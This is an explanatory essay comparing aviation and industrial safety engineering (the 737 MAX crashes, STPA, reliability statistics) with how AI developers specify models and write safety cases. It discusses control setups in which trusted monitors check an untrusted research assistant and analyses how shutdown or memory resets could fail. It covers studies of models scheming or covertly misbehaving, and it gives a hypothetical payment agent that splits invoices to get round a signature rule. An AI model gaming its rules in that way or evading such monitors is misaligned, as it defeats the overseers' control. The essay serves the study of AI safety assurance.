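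Boeing tested the assumptions in a flight simulator, but the engineers moved the stabiliser without simulating a cause, which made the tests much easier than the real failure. A faulty sensor would also have set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the American accident investigator, the NTSB, criticises Boeing for never evaluating how all these alerts together would affect pilots.

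KNKT found two more gaps in the tests. They moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, the original limit, although Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations at the new limit were enough to move it through that full range. The tests also left out repeated activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed these and judged them no worse than a single one, reasoning that pilots would correct each activation.

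The "major" rating then shaped the design. It allows a failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, while the next rating, "hazardous", allows one in 10 million and generally means using two sensors. From the size of the MAX fleet, KNKT roughly estimated one sensor failure per million hours, which was rare enough for "major" but ten times too frequent for "hazardous". The "major" rating also meant that Boeing did not have to do the fault tree analysis or the failure modes and effects analysis, which might have exposed the reliance on one sensor. The process was circular, because the rating determined how much analysis was required, and only further analysis would have shown that the rating was wrong.

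### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air MAX. It read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. On the flight to Jakarta that evening, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned the captain that the aircraft was diving. After 12 activations, the captain disconnected the electric trim with two cut-out switches. Working this out had taken 3 minutes and 40 seconds. The crew flew on to Jakarta, where the captain's entry in the maintenance log mentioned the speed and altitude warnings, but not the stick shaker or the cut-out switches.

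A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. Their manuals did not mention MCAS, because Boeing regarded it as an automatic function that pilots would not normally encounter. Over six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it with the thumb switches, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts electric nose-down trim, but Boeing had designed the aircraft so that this did not work while MCAS was acting. The force on the column eventually exceeded 100 pounds, although regulations allow at most 75. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died.

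In November, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor reading on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. The crew used the cut-out switches, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down. They had to keep pulling on the column and could not trim by hand. Based on flight data, the switches appear to have been on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS acted once more and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

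Ethiopian investigators concluded in their final report that repeated MCAS commands, triggered by the faulty reading, most probably caused the crash (quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The NTSB contested the report, but in 2019 it had also traced the commands to that reading.

### How far the crashes support the claim about requirements

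Boeing then changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to an erroneous reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can override with the column. Each of these three new requirements can be stated in a sentence, but implementing the old specification better would not have added any of them. This strongly supports Bloomfield and Rushby's argument.

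The claim that verification failures have caused no accidents needs a qualification. The Boeing 737 MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the warning did not work on the Lion Air aircraft that crashed. The Indonesian investigator KNKT found that the software did not match the description used for certification, and that neither Boeing nor the FAA had noticed. This was a failure of verification, and KNKT counts it among the factors that contributed to the crash because the warning might have led mechanics to the bad sensor the night before.

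MCAS would have depended on one sensor even with a working warning, so the requirements were still the larger fault. But it is safer to claim that no accident came from a verification failure alone than that verification has never failed.

### Software that nobody can fully describe

The specification for MCAS was clear but wrong. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds argues that most software doesn't have a clear specification. Dodds works at Galois, which does formal verification for clients, so he has often had to ask them what their software is supposed to do.

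Dodds distinguishes software that is difficult to verify from software that is merely expensive to verify. Researchers have already built a formally verified compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would take a lot of money, but people know roughly how to do it. They could not begin to verify a web browser, because nobody can state precisely what a browser must do. Dodds suspects that no coherent statement is possible.

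People have written good specifications for compilers, cryptographic libraries, microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) and parsers, which break input into its parts. These specifications tend to use fairly simple mathematics that is easy to reason about, and to draw a clear boundary between the system and everything else. Users and designers also tend to agree on what the system should do, and those requirements don't change much when the system does.

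Elsewhere, Dodds finds too many partial specifications, none of which match each other. One client offers two slides and another a 7,000-page document. When Galois finds that the software contradicts the document, the client may reply that the difference doesn't matter, or that the team changed that part six months ago. When he asks whether the software should allow some unusual behaviour, clients often haven't thought about it. They usually haven't needed to, because a vague document that people can interpret is good enough for most work.

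The PDF document format has been hard to specify formally, despite its well-maintained standard and huge supply of examples. People who cannot open a file tend to blame their PDF reader, so the makers of these programs try to repair faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Galois worked for several years on a formal specification, but the result matched neither what the programs do nor any agreed view of what they should do. For most of the files in a large collection of PDFs, Galois could not say whether they were good or bad.

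Dodds expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, after which people would quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because a proof doesn't establish what people want a system to do. AI models have since become very good at writing machine-checked proofs, so this problem is now more urgent. It also limits how much safety to expect from better provers, since a proof that MCAS met its specification would not have made either crash less likely.

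Safety engineers can often manage without the complete description that Dodds says is missing, because they can set a precise limit on one kind of behaviour without specifying all the others. In one of his own examples, the compiler for the programming language Rust guarantees that a program written in the safe part of the language will not make memory errors, even if nobody has written down the program's overall purpose.

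### OpenAI's Model Spec beside an aviation rule

Developers of general-purpose models have begun to publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) starts from three goals: empowering users and developers, preventing serious harm, and protecting OpenAI's licence to operate. These goals can conflict, so most of the document's structure concerns whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither users nor developers can override the hard rules. Most of these are prohibitions, such as not helping someone make a bomb. A larger set of defaults covers matters such as tone and objectivity, and users can change many of them. Short examples show good and bad answers to borderline requests.

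One clause covers side effects when a model acts on a user's behalf. The model should minimize irreversible actions, act in proportion to the task, avoid unpleasant surprises and prefer reversible steps. It should balance these aims against finishing the task quickly and well.

Under a comparable American aviation rule, pilots must be able to initially counteract a failure of an automatic system such as MCAS without "exceptional pilot skill or strength", either by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal way.

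"Exceptional skill" is no more exact than "proportionate", but the aviation text is supported by more specific requirements. A neighbouring rule limits the force on the column to 75 pounds for a short effort with both hands and 10 pounds for a long one. Guidance gives the pilots' reaction time, and a manufacturer has to demonstrate compliance before the aircraft carries passengers. Under these limits, the 103 pounds of force recorded on the Lion Air flight was too much.

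Suppose a user asks an AI agent to free some disk space and the agent deletes a three-year-old backup. Testers may disagree about whether that was proportionate or reckless, and OpenAI's description of the clause gives no figure that would settle it. Achiam wanted a specification with error tolerances, but OpenAI, where he works, has so far written something closer to his pages of desired behaviour. A tolerance for this case might, for example, allow the agent to delete an unrecoverable file without asking in at most one task in 10,000.

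Numbers would not be enough, as the MAX shows. The aviation rule was sound, and the 75 pounds and three seconds were precise, but Boeing still reached the wrong conclusion because its assumptions about pilots did not hold in a noisy cockpit full of warnings. A tolerance for deleted files could fail in the same way if the testers used only tidy computers with everything labelled.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because the document usually describes behaviour that the company hopes to reach within three months. Training also cannot cover every situation, and it sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI has released to measure the gap. The tests cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples each. They resemble the test cases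 that Dodds recommends as partial specifications, which are easy to write and immediately useful. A few examples can show that a model misunderstands a rule, but they give little indication of whether it breaks the rule once in 100 conversations or once in 100,000.

### Listing only what must never happen

If nobody can describe everything a system should do, engineers might specify only what it must never do. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that STPA works this way. The commenter's example is equipment that lightning must not strike. Its designers have to treat "outdoors in a thunderstorm" as a state that the design should prevent.

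Boeing's three changes to MCAS also limit what it may do and specify little about how it should improve the handling. For a general-purpose model, prohibitions have the further advantage of leaving users free to do things the developer never thought of. OpenAI gives a similar reason for having few hard rules.

Byrnes considers this proposal in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* and rejects it for the kind of AI that could found and run a company. If developers train such an AI to obey the letter of a list of prohibitions, it will find loopholes however long the list is. If they train it to obey the spirit, a long list is unnecessary, because "Don't do bad things" would work just as well. He doesn't see why obedience to the spirit of 300 pages should be any easier to engineer than obedience to the spirit of that one line. Nobody understands how to do either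 in the way that engineers understood the Parker Solar Probe's sensor.

The agent that pays a company's suppliers, from an earlier section, shows how a system can follow the wording of its rules and still defeat their purpose. Suppose the owner forbids any payment above £10,000 without a signature. The agent has an invoice for £24,000 and a discount that expires tonight, so it sends three payments of £8,000. The owner then limits the weekly total for each supplier, and next month the agent pays part of a bill to the supplier's parent company, which again breaks no rule.

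Safety engineers who work on robots and drones would not find this surprising. They already write requirements as if the machine will meet them in the narrowest and most inconvenient way, and they repeatedly check how it could satisfy the wording and still cause harm. They don't expect the final wording to be complete, so they also restrict where the machine may operate, add controls that don't depend on how it applies the requirements, and have outsiders challenge the design.

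The payment agent's daily limit of £50,000 is such a control if the bank enforces it. The agent cannot get around the limit by splitting invoices, because the bank counts the total that leaves the account. The limit keeps the damage bearable but does not make the agent behave well, and the agent could still waste £50,000 every day.

Prohibitions taken literally therefore work best when they name the harmful result rather than one way of causing it, and when something outside the system's control can measure that result. A limit on the pressure in the chemical vessel meets both conditions, as does a rule that a drone must stay inside a block of airspace, but "Don't break the law" meets neither. The engineers' habit of hostile reading works only while reviewers can find the loopholes before the system does. A team can spend weeks on what a delivery robot might do at a kerb, but it could not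 do the same for Byrnes's AI founder, whose loopholes might lie in kinds of business that do not exist yet. His argument is strong for the AI founder and much weaker for the robot.

Byrnes is less convincing when he says that a list meant to convey the spirit might as well have one item. OpenAI points out that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to argue about, and the model would decide the disputed cases. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI wants the model to write it without first demanding an ethical justification. Plenty of decent people would disagree, and they can object only because OpenAI published the example. The disagreement is about values, so greater intelligence would not remove it.

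A long list of rules therefore helps with validation, because people can check whether these are the rules they want, but it helps much less with verification. OpenAI warns that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. This is close to what Byrnes fears, and a longer Model Spec would not prevent it.

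## Can a general-purpose model be assessed without a defined use?

The regulator could limit a pilot's pull on the column to 75 pounds because it knew that a trained adult would be flying the aeroplane with two hands. OpenAI cannot know most of the uses that customers will find for a model, so it isn't obvious that safety engineers can assess such a model at all.

### The case against "general" safety

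Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a general-purpose model can't be assessed without a defined use. No standard method exists for assessing "general" safety, and they think the task would be intractable because an analyst would have to consider every hazard in every possible setting. They compare the problem with type certification, in which an aviation regulator approves a particular design against the airworthiness requirements for that kind of aircraft. Nobody certifies a generic vehicle for air, road and sea. In their view, AI companies attempt something similar when they rely on general tests, and a model's score on puzzles is a poor guide to whether it can safely help choose military targets.

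Suppose a model gets one unit conversion in 1,000 wrong, and three products each use it for 10,000 conversions a day. In a recipe app, about ten dishes a day go wrong. In software that calculates children's medicines, ten children a day get the wrong dose. In a third product, which also calculates doses, a separate program catches 99% of the errors, so one wrong dose gets through every ten days. The model's error rate is the same in all three products, but the harm differs, so no single figure could describe how safe the model is.

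This argument is strong for harm that results from mistakes, but weaker for harm that requires an ability the model may not have. The maker of a watch battery doesn't know which products will contain it, but can still rule out electrocution because the battery's voltage is too low. The maker can't rule out every kind of harm, since the same battery can kill a toddler who swallows it.

### Harms that a model is too weak to cause

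Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to general-purpose models in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They proposed that a developer should write a safety case before a major decision such as a release. Independent reviewers would examine the case before it went to the decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator. Buhl and colleagues accepted that the "setting" would often be open-ended use by a very large number of people. Their sketch of a safety case has four parts.

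| Part | Purpose | Example in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | States what the case covers and when it expires | A model open to anyone with a free online account |
| Objective | Defines "safe enough" | Less than one chance in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more |
| Argument | Explains why the model meets the objective | The model has none of the abilities that experts consider dangerous |
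| Evidence | Supports the argument | Test results, expert consultation, a report by outside testers, a forecast of improvements |

Buhl and colleagues call this an *inability argument*. It removes the need to list every use, because a model that cannot help anyone to build a biological weapon will not do so in any product. But it also requires that the experts have identified all the abilities that matter and set the limits low enough, and that the tests reveal a model that has crossed a limit. Users also find ways to get more out of a model after its release, so the sketch allows for a year of better prompts and tools and for some further training. A developer that exceeds this allowance has to write a new case.

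Buhl and colleagues preferred safety cases to fixed rules for frontier AI because nobody is sure which precautions work, and rules would soon be out of date. But judging a safety case is subjective, so a weak one may pass, and a regulator may come to depend on the industry's expertise. They also acknowledged that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

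Buhl and colleagues concede much to Khlaaf and Myers West. An inability argument about weapons doesn't cover the wrong doses, and Buhl and colleagues list harm from malfunctions as an open problem. They say that assessing every risk scenario individually is virtually impossible, and suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for particular applications rather than for general release.

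An inability argument also fails once a model improves enough to have the dangerous ability. The developer can instead argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, that the model reliably refrains from causing it, or that other AI systems have checked the model and judged it safe. In 2024 no established method could support any of these arguments. The argument from safeguards, known as a *control* argument, makes the setting relevant again, because safeguards depend on who is monitoring the model and how they can intervene.

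### STPA in an imaginary AI company

STPA starts with a diagram of who controls what, so it suits control arguments well. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to a scenario in which an AI company uses a model as a research assistant. The model writes code, runs experiments, browses the web and has access to valuable secret code, but nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Mylius took the scenario from a safety case sketch by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, so he had an existing argument to compare with his results.

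His control structure contains about a dozen people, teams and programs. A staff member gives the assistant a task through routing software, which also clears the assistant's memory between tasks. The software sends the assistant's work to a weaker but trusted model, which checks it for anything suspicious. Suspicious work goes to a human auditor, or back to the trusted model for rewriting. Another program checks each request for company files. A security team maintains the whole system and can shut the assistant down, while an evaluator regularly tests the monitors and the auditor with fake attacks.

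Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then examined one hazard, the assistant sending secret data out of the company, and the resulting loss of the company's intellectual property. For every command in the diagram, he asked how it could go wrong in each of the four ways STPA defines. The table gives his answers for two commands.

| | Security team shuts down the assistant | Routing software clears the assistant's memory |
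|---|---|---|
| Command missing or ineffective | The team does nothing while data leaks | The reset fails and old information remains |
| Command given when it does harm | The team shuts it down although nothing has leaked | The reset comes in the middle of a complex task |
| Wrong time | The team waits after an attempted leak | The reset comes too late, after the next task has begun |
| Wrong duration | The assistant stays off long after the investigation | Does not apply |

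He then looked for causes. The security team might delay the shutdown because the company urgently wants a research result. Its members might believe that closer monitoring will be enough, or underestimate the harm a leak would do. They might also want to shut the assistant down but lack the authority to overrule the research managers. The memory reset might fail because of an ordinary software bug. The routing software would then have a false process model, like Mars Polar Lander's, and treat the memory as empty when it wasn't. Nothing in the design checks whether a reset has worked, so the software would not detect the error.

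Both findings lead to clear requirements. The company could let the security team shut the assistant down without anyone's permission, and have a program inspect the memory after each reset. Korbak and colleagues did not mean their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius found that addressing such causes would strengthen it. The finding about authority is more valuable because no test of the model could have revealed it.

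However, the trial was small and used an imaginary company. Mylius traced only four unsafe commands to their causes, and he chose those four as illustrations. He didn't have a second team analyse the same system by another method, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Like any STPA, his analysis doesn't estimate how probable the causes are. He recommends that one or two people inside an AI company try it on a real system. The work involved may be modest, judging by Google's trial of STPA on the reliability of its ordinary services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, if corrected early, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

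Unlike a general release, the trial also had a defined use. Mylius knew who would give the assistant its tasks, which files it could open and who could switch it off. An AI company knows these things about its own offices, so it has no excuse for leaving out hazard analysis there. For models it sells, it can draw only its own part of the diagram, such as the filters on requests, the checks on users' identity and the team that responds to incidents. It can't draw the customer's staff and equipment, where much of the harm would occur.

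### One branch of a real safety case

Google DeepMind has published one of the few detailed safety cases for an actual model. Mary Phuong and colleagues wrote it in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The worry behind it is that a capable model might hide what it is doing from the people who supervise it. One branch of the argument runs as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend.
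2. To cause such harm, it would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and also have a basic awareness of its own situation.
3. It would need that much stealth because people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm.
4. The evidence is a short passage stating that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.

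In a second branch, test results are the evidence that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. If step 2 is true, lacking either is enough to show that the model is not dangerous, but otherwise the model could fail every test of stealth and still be dangerous.

Six reviewers spent about four person-months on this case, using Bloomfield and Rushby's approach of searching for doubts that could defeat it. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), identifies step 3 as poorly supported. Google DeepMind labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither and regard the passage as an intuitive analogy.

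They also found counter-examples in which serious damage didn't require stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. People at both companies had access to a system where one change could do enormous damage, and the usual checks didn't stop the faulty one.

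Only the CrowdStrike case meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which is a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. But one case is enough to refute a claim that such harm cannot happen. The case counts even though it was an accident, because someone who sent out the same update on purpose would have done the same damage before anyone could react.

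Google DeepMind could repair step 3 by adding that the model has no access to any system where a single accepted change could do severe harm. That might well be true, but it would be a claim about where the company uses the model, not about the model's abilities, so this inability argument depends on a setting after all. Google DeepMind describes the setting as "internal deployment", which the reviewers found unclear. It could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search.

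The reviewers could not tell what counts as severe harm in the case, or whether "the model" includes the tools and long-term memory that people connect to it. They also wanted to know what would make the case invalid, because situational awareness makes a model more useful and the developer is working to increase that awareness. If Google DeepMind has a hazard analysis or safety requirements derived from one, the reviewers did not have access to them.

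Still, the reviewers praised the case for being unusually explicit, and they could find the weak step only because Google DeepMind had written it down. They were unsure whether the company had used the case to decide on the model's release or had written it purely as research. If it was research, it would be unfair to judge it like a licence application.

### How safety-assurance researchers would build the case

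Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize AI developers for starting their safety cases too late, but they also find steps missing in other published sketches. For example, a template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues uses test evidence as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. An engineer would expect an intermediate argument explaining why a model that failed these tests could not succeed at others.

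Feakins and colleagues also object to considering only catastrophes, which Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in an influential 2024 paper, define as events causing billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. If training had given a model a slightly wrong goal, safety engineers would record that goal as a hazard straight away, without waiting for damage on that scale, and then estimate how much harm it could do. They would therefore not overlook a hazard because its first effects were small.

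Their own worked case begins with the goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Under this goal, it addresses two dangers. One is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but has others. The other is that a model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, the case describes what the developer does during development, at release and afterwards, with evidence for each stage.

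Feakins and colleagues explain the reasoning about weapons in most detail. A model can provide information about weapons because its training data contain it, and the data are too vast for a developer to remove all of it. The developer therefore uses people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds *deliberative alignment*, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The developer must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Training on people's ratings also tends to make models flatter their users, and the developer may decide to accept that too.

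The last step is the weakest, because the case includes no estimate of how much of the weapons risk is left. Its evidence is published studies showing that the methods can help, but not how well they work on a given model. On deceptive alignment, Feakins and colleagues mention a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment reduced covert misbehaviour from over 10% of test cases to under 1%. But even if the rate in real use were only 0.1%, a model that carried out a million tasks a day would misbehave in 1,000 of them, and the case would need to include an account of what those failures could lead to.

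Feakins and colleagues would use the British ALARP principle to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. They recognise that if a model has even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the possible harm seems infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem because a company may stop adding precautions when the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It is hard to see how, because if the harm really is infinite, no cost is disproportionate and the company could never stop. To use ALARP, the company would need a finite estimate of the harm, or an upper limit on its probability set by someone else.

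Their case, which they present as a basic illustration to build on, doesn't define a use for the model either. But its division into stages helps to show what a developer can assess without knowing the use. If a developer removes material on nerve agents from the training data, the model lacks that knowledge in every product, at least until someone supplies it again. A filter on the developer's own servers protects only the people who reach the model through those servers. The parts of a safety case about decisions made before and during training therefore depend least on knowing the use, and the sketches that Feakins and colleagues criticise cover those decisions least.

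### What developers publish in 2026

Google DeepMind and Anthropic come closest to publishing safety cases. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches one of these levels if it can give people with modest resources enough help with weapons to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The company then writes a safety case, and an internal "governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before release. A model that reaches none of the framework's thresholds counts as acceptable because it should lack the abilities needed to cause such harm, which makes the inability argument the company's normal policy.

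The thresholds depend on estimates of how much harm a model might add. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls the company's estimates for weapons "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. The company uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve attention. That is a sensible use of rough estimates, but they cannot show that a model stays within a limit.

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. In October 2025 it released a trial report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), with an internal review and one by METR. Regular reports followed in February and August 2026. The August report has 186 pages and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. Under its *Responsible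 Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes these reports with some redactions and aims to have outsiders review them.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes how Anthropic's risk assessments changed in six months. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and revised its assessment of some weapons risks as a result. Safety engineers want a safety case to change in this way when the facts change. The gap also shows that an argument based on safeguards weakens when a filter stops working, while an argument that the model doesn't know how to make a weapon is unaffected.

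Other developers mostly publish thresholds and test results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found the testing narrow and its validity weak. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for assessing risk, because of its broader tests and its work with outside testers, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall. Broad testing would provide much of the evidence for a safety case, but somebody still has to argue from the results that the risk stays below a stated limit.

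### What a regulator receives

Nuclear operators, offshore oil and gas companies and railways in some countries must have a regulator approve their safety case before they get a licence. Buhl and colleagues note that nuclear regulators often comment on early drafts as well. The table compares what nuclear and aviation regulators receive with what the leading AI developers publish.

| | Nuclear or aviation regulator | Reader of AI developers' documents |
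|---|---|---|
| What the evidence is about | One plant or aircraft design with a known use | One model, or all of a company's models, in many possible uses |
| Who sets the limit | Usually the regulator | The developer, mostly as a capability threshold |
| Hazard analysis and safety requirements | Included | Mostly absent or unpublished |
| Who decides | The regulator | The developer |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a regulator sees confidential documents that an ordinary reader does not. METR's position is closer to a regulator's, since its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on material that Anthropic had not published. METR could publish its criticism of the February report but, unlike a regulator, could not withhold a licence.

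Google DeepMind's policy on informing governments is almost the reverse of licensing. The company aims to share relevant information if it finds that a model has reached a critical level and poses a material risk to the public that safeguards have not removed. A government would then hear about the models that the company considers dangerous, whereas an aviation regulator has to see the evidence for aircraft that the manufacturer considers safe, as Boeing mistakenly considered the 737 MAX.

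The company also considers what other publicly available models can do. If a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help with weaker safeguards, releasing another adds less risk, because a criminal would use the rival's model instead. But an aircraft maker could not win approval for a fault by pointing out that a competitor's aircraft has it too. If every AI developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

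Customers who build products with a model know how it will be used, so they could in principle complete the assessment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write some of their software. RobotCorp needs a safety case for the agent as a component, much as a carmaker needs one for a motor that another company designed. The paper uses Google DeepMind's published case as a stand-in, but that case relies partly on oversight inside Google, which RobotCorp doesn't have. Switching the agent off also wouldn't fix faulty code in robots already sold.

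Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers would benefit from component safety cases, and that frontier developers do not currently provide them. Without one, RobotCorp is in the position of an engineer who has bought software of unknown origin. It can check all the agent's code itself, or fit the robots with a guard that limits their speed and force regardless of the code's commands.

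## Can enough evidence be gathered before the system is used?

RobotCorp could also test its robots for a long time before selling any. If they ran for 10,000 hours without a dangerous failure, customers would want to know how likely one was in the next 10,000. Statisticians can answer this fairly precisely, and safety engineers found the answer discouraging long before anyone asked the question about AI.

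### From failure-free hours to a failure rate

If dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−λT). When λ is 3/T, that chance is e⁻³, or about 5%, and at higher rates it is lower. After T failure-free hours, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because e^(−4.6) is about 1%. RobotCorp's 10,000 hours would show, at 95% confidence, that its robots fail dangerously less than once in about 3,300 hours on average.

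Here, 95% confidence means that a system right at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this system is good enough, which also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test.

The same rule applies to systems that act only on demand. The shutdown on the chemical vessel is allowed to fail once in 120 demands, so 360 successful demands in a row would support the claim at 95% confidence, and technicians could run that many in a few days. Gathering enough evidence is much harder for systems that operate continuously. The table shows the failure-free hours that Ladkin lists for each safety integrity level, converts them to years, and adds the usual figure for an airliner's critical systems.

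| Failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours needed, 95% confidence | The same in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 |
| 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 |
| 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ (airliner) | 3 billion | 342,000 |

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why the strict airliner figure is reasonable. If 1,000 aircraft stay in service for 30 years, a system that only just meets the limit has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically on at least one of them, and an airliner has many such systems.

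Testing can take too long even when many copies of a system run at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and they could rarely afford more than ten.

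Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system normally has long pauses between inputs. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to cut. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years of testing would shrink to about 16 months. But testers also have to check whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

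Computers have become much faster since then. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated test set-up at a British defence laboratory that ran and checked 320 cases a second on each processor core. In less than a day, a 32-core machine could try every possible input to a small control algorithm that reads three 8-bit numbers and three switches, about 134 million combinations. Ashmore concludes that engineers can now usefully quantify the reliability of some software, though he still finds it hard to believe that real-time software could be tested for millions of hours. Nobody could test a language model exhaustively in this way, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words already allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences.

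### Repairs, track records and prior belief

Testers usually find failures, and programmers then repair the faults behind them. Littlewood and Strigini use data from a military-style command and control system to show that further testing brings diminishing returns. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

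Butler and Finelli extended the reliability trend for one experimental program to the level that aircraft need. Programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester of a safety-critical program would restart the count of failure-free hours after each repair.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer should expect after a test with no failures. Suppose the observer knows nothing about the program and initially treats every failure rate as equally likely. After T hours without failure, high rates are much less plausible, because a program with a high rate would probably have failed. Averaging over the possible rates, weighted by how plausible each now is, gives a chance of T/(T + t) that the program runs another t hours without failure. RobotCorp's 10,000 hours without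 failure therefore imply an even chance of 10,000 more, and only a 9% chance of 100,000 more.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can expect it to run longer without failure, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier reasons rather than the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers want to show that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but they can test it for only a thousand hours. They essentially have to believe it has that chance before they begin testing.

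Engineers of bridges and engines can often justify such beliefs because they understand the physics and can build something stronger than it needs to be. Software has no comparable safety margin. A developer's track record also adds less confidence than it seems to. If all ten programs built with a method have been highly reliable, an observer with no other information should still give the eleventh a one in twelve chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a track record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

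The standard for aircraft software therefore prescribes good practice rather than a numerical limit on software errors, since no available method could confirm that a program met such a limit. Littlewood and Strigini complained that the authorities required a very low failure rate and then certified software by "some other, insufficient method". The good safety record of aircraft software since then suggests that the practices work, but it doesn't refute the complaint, because people learned how reliable the software was by flying with it.

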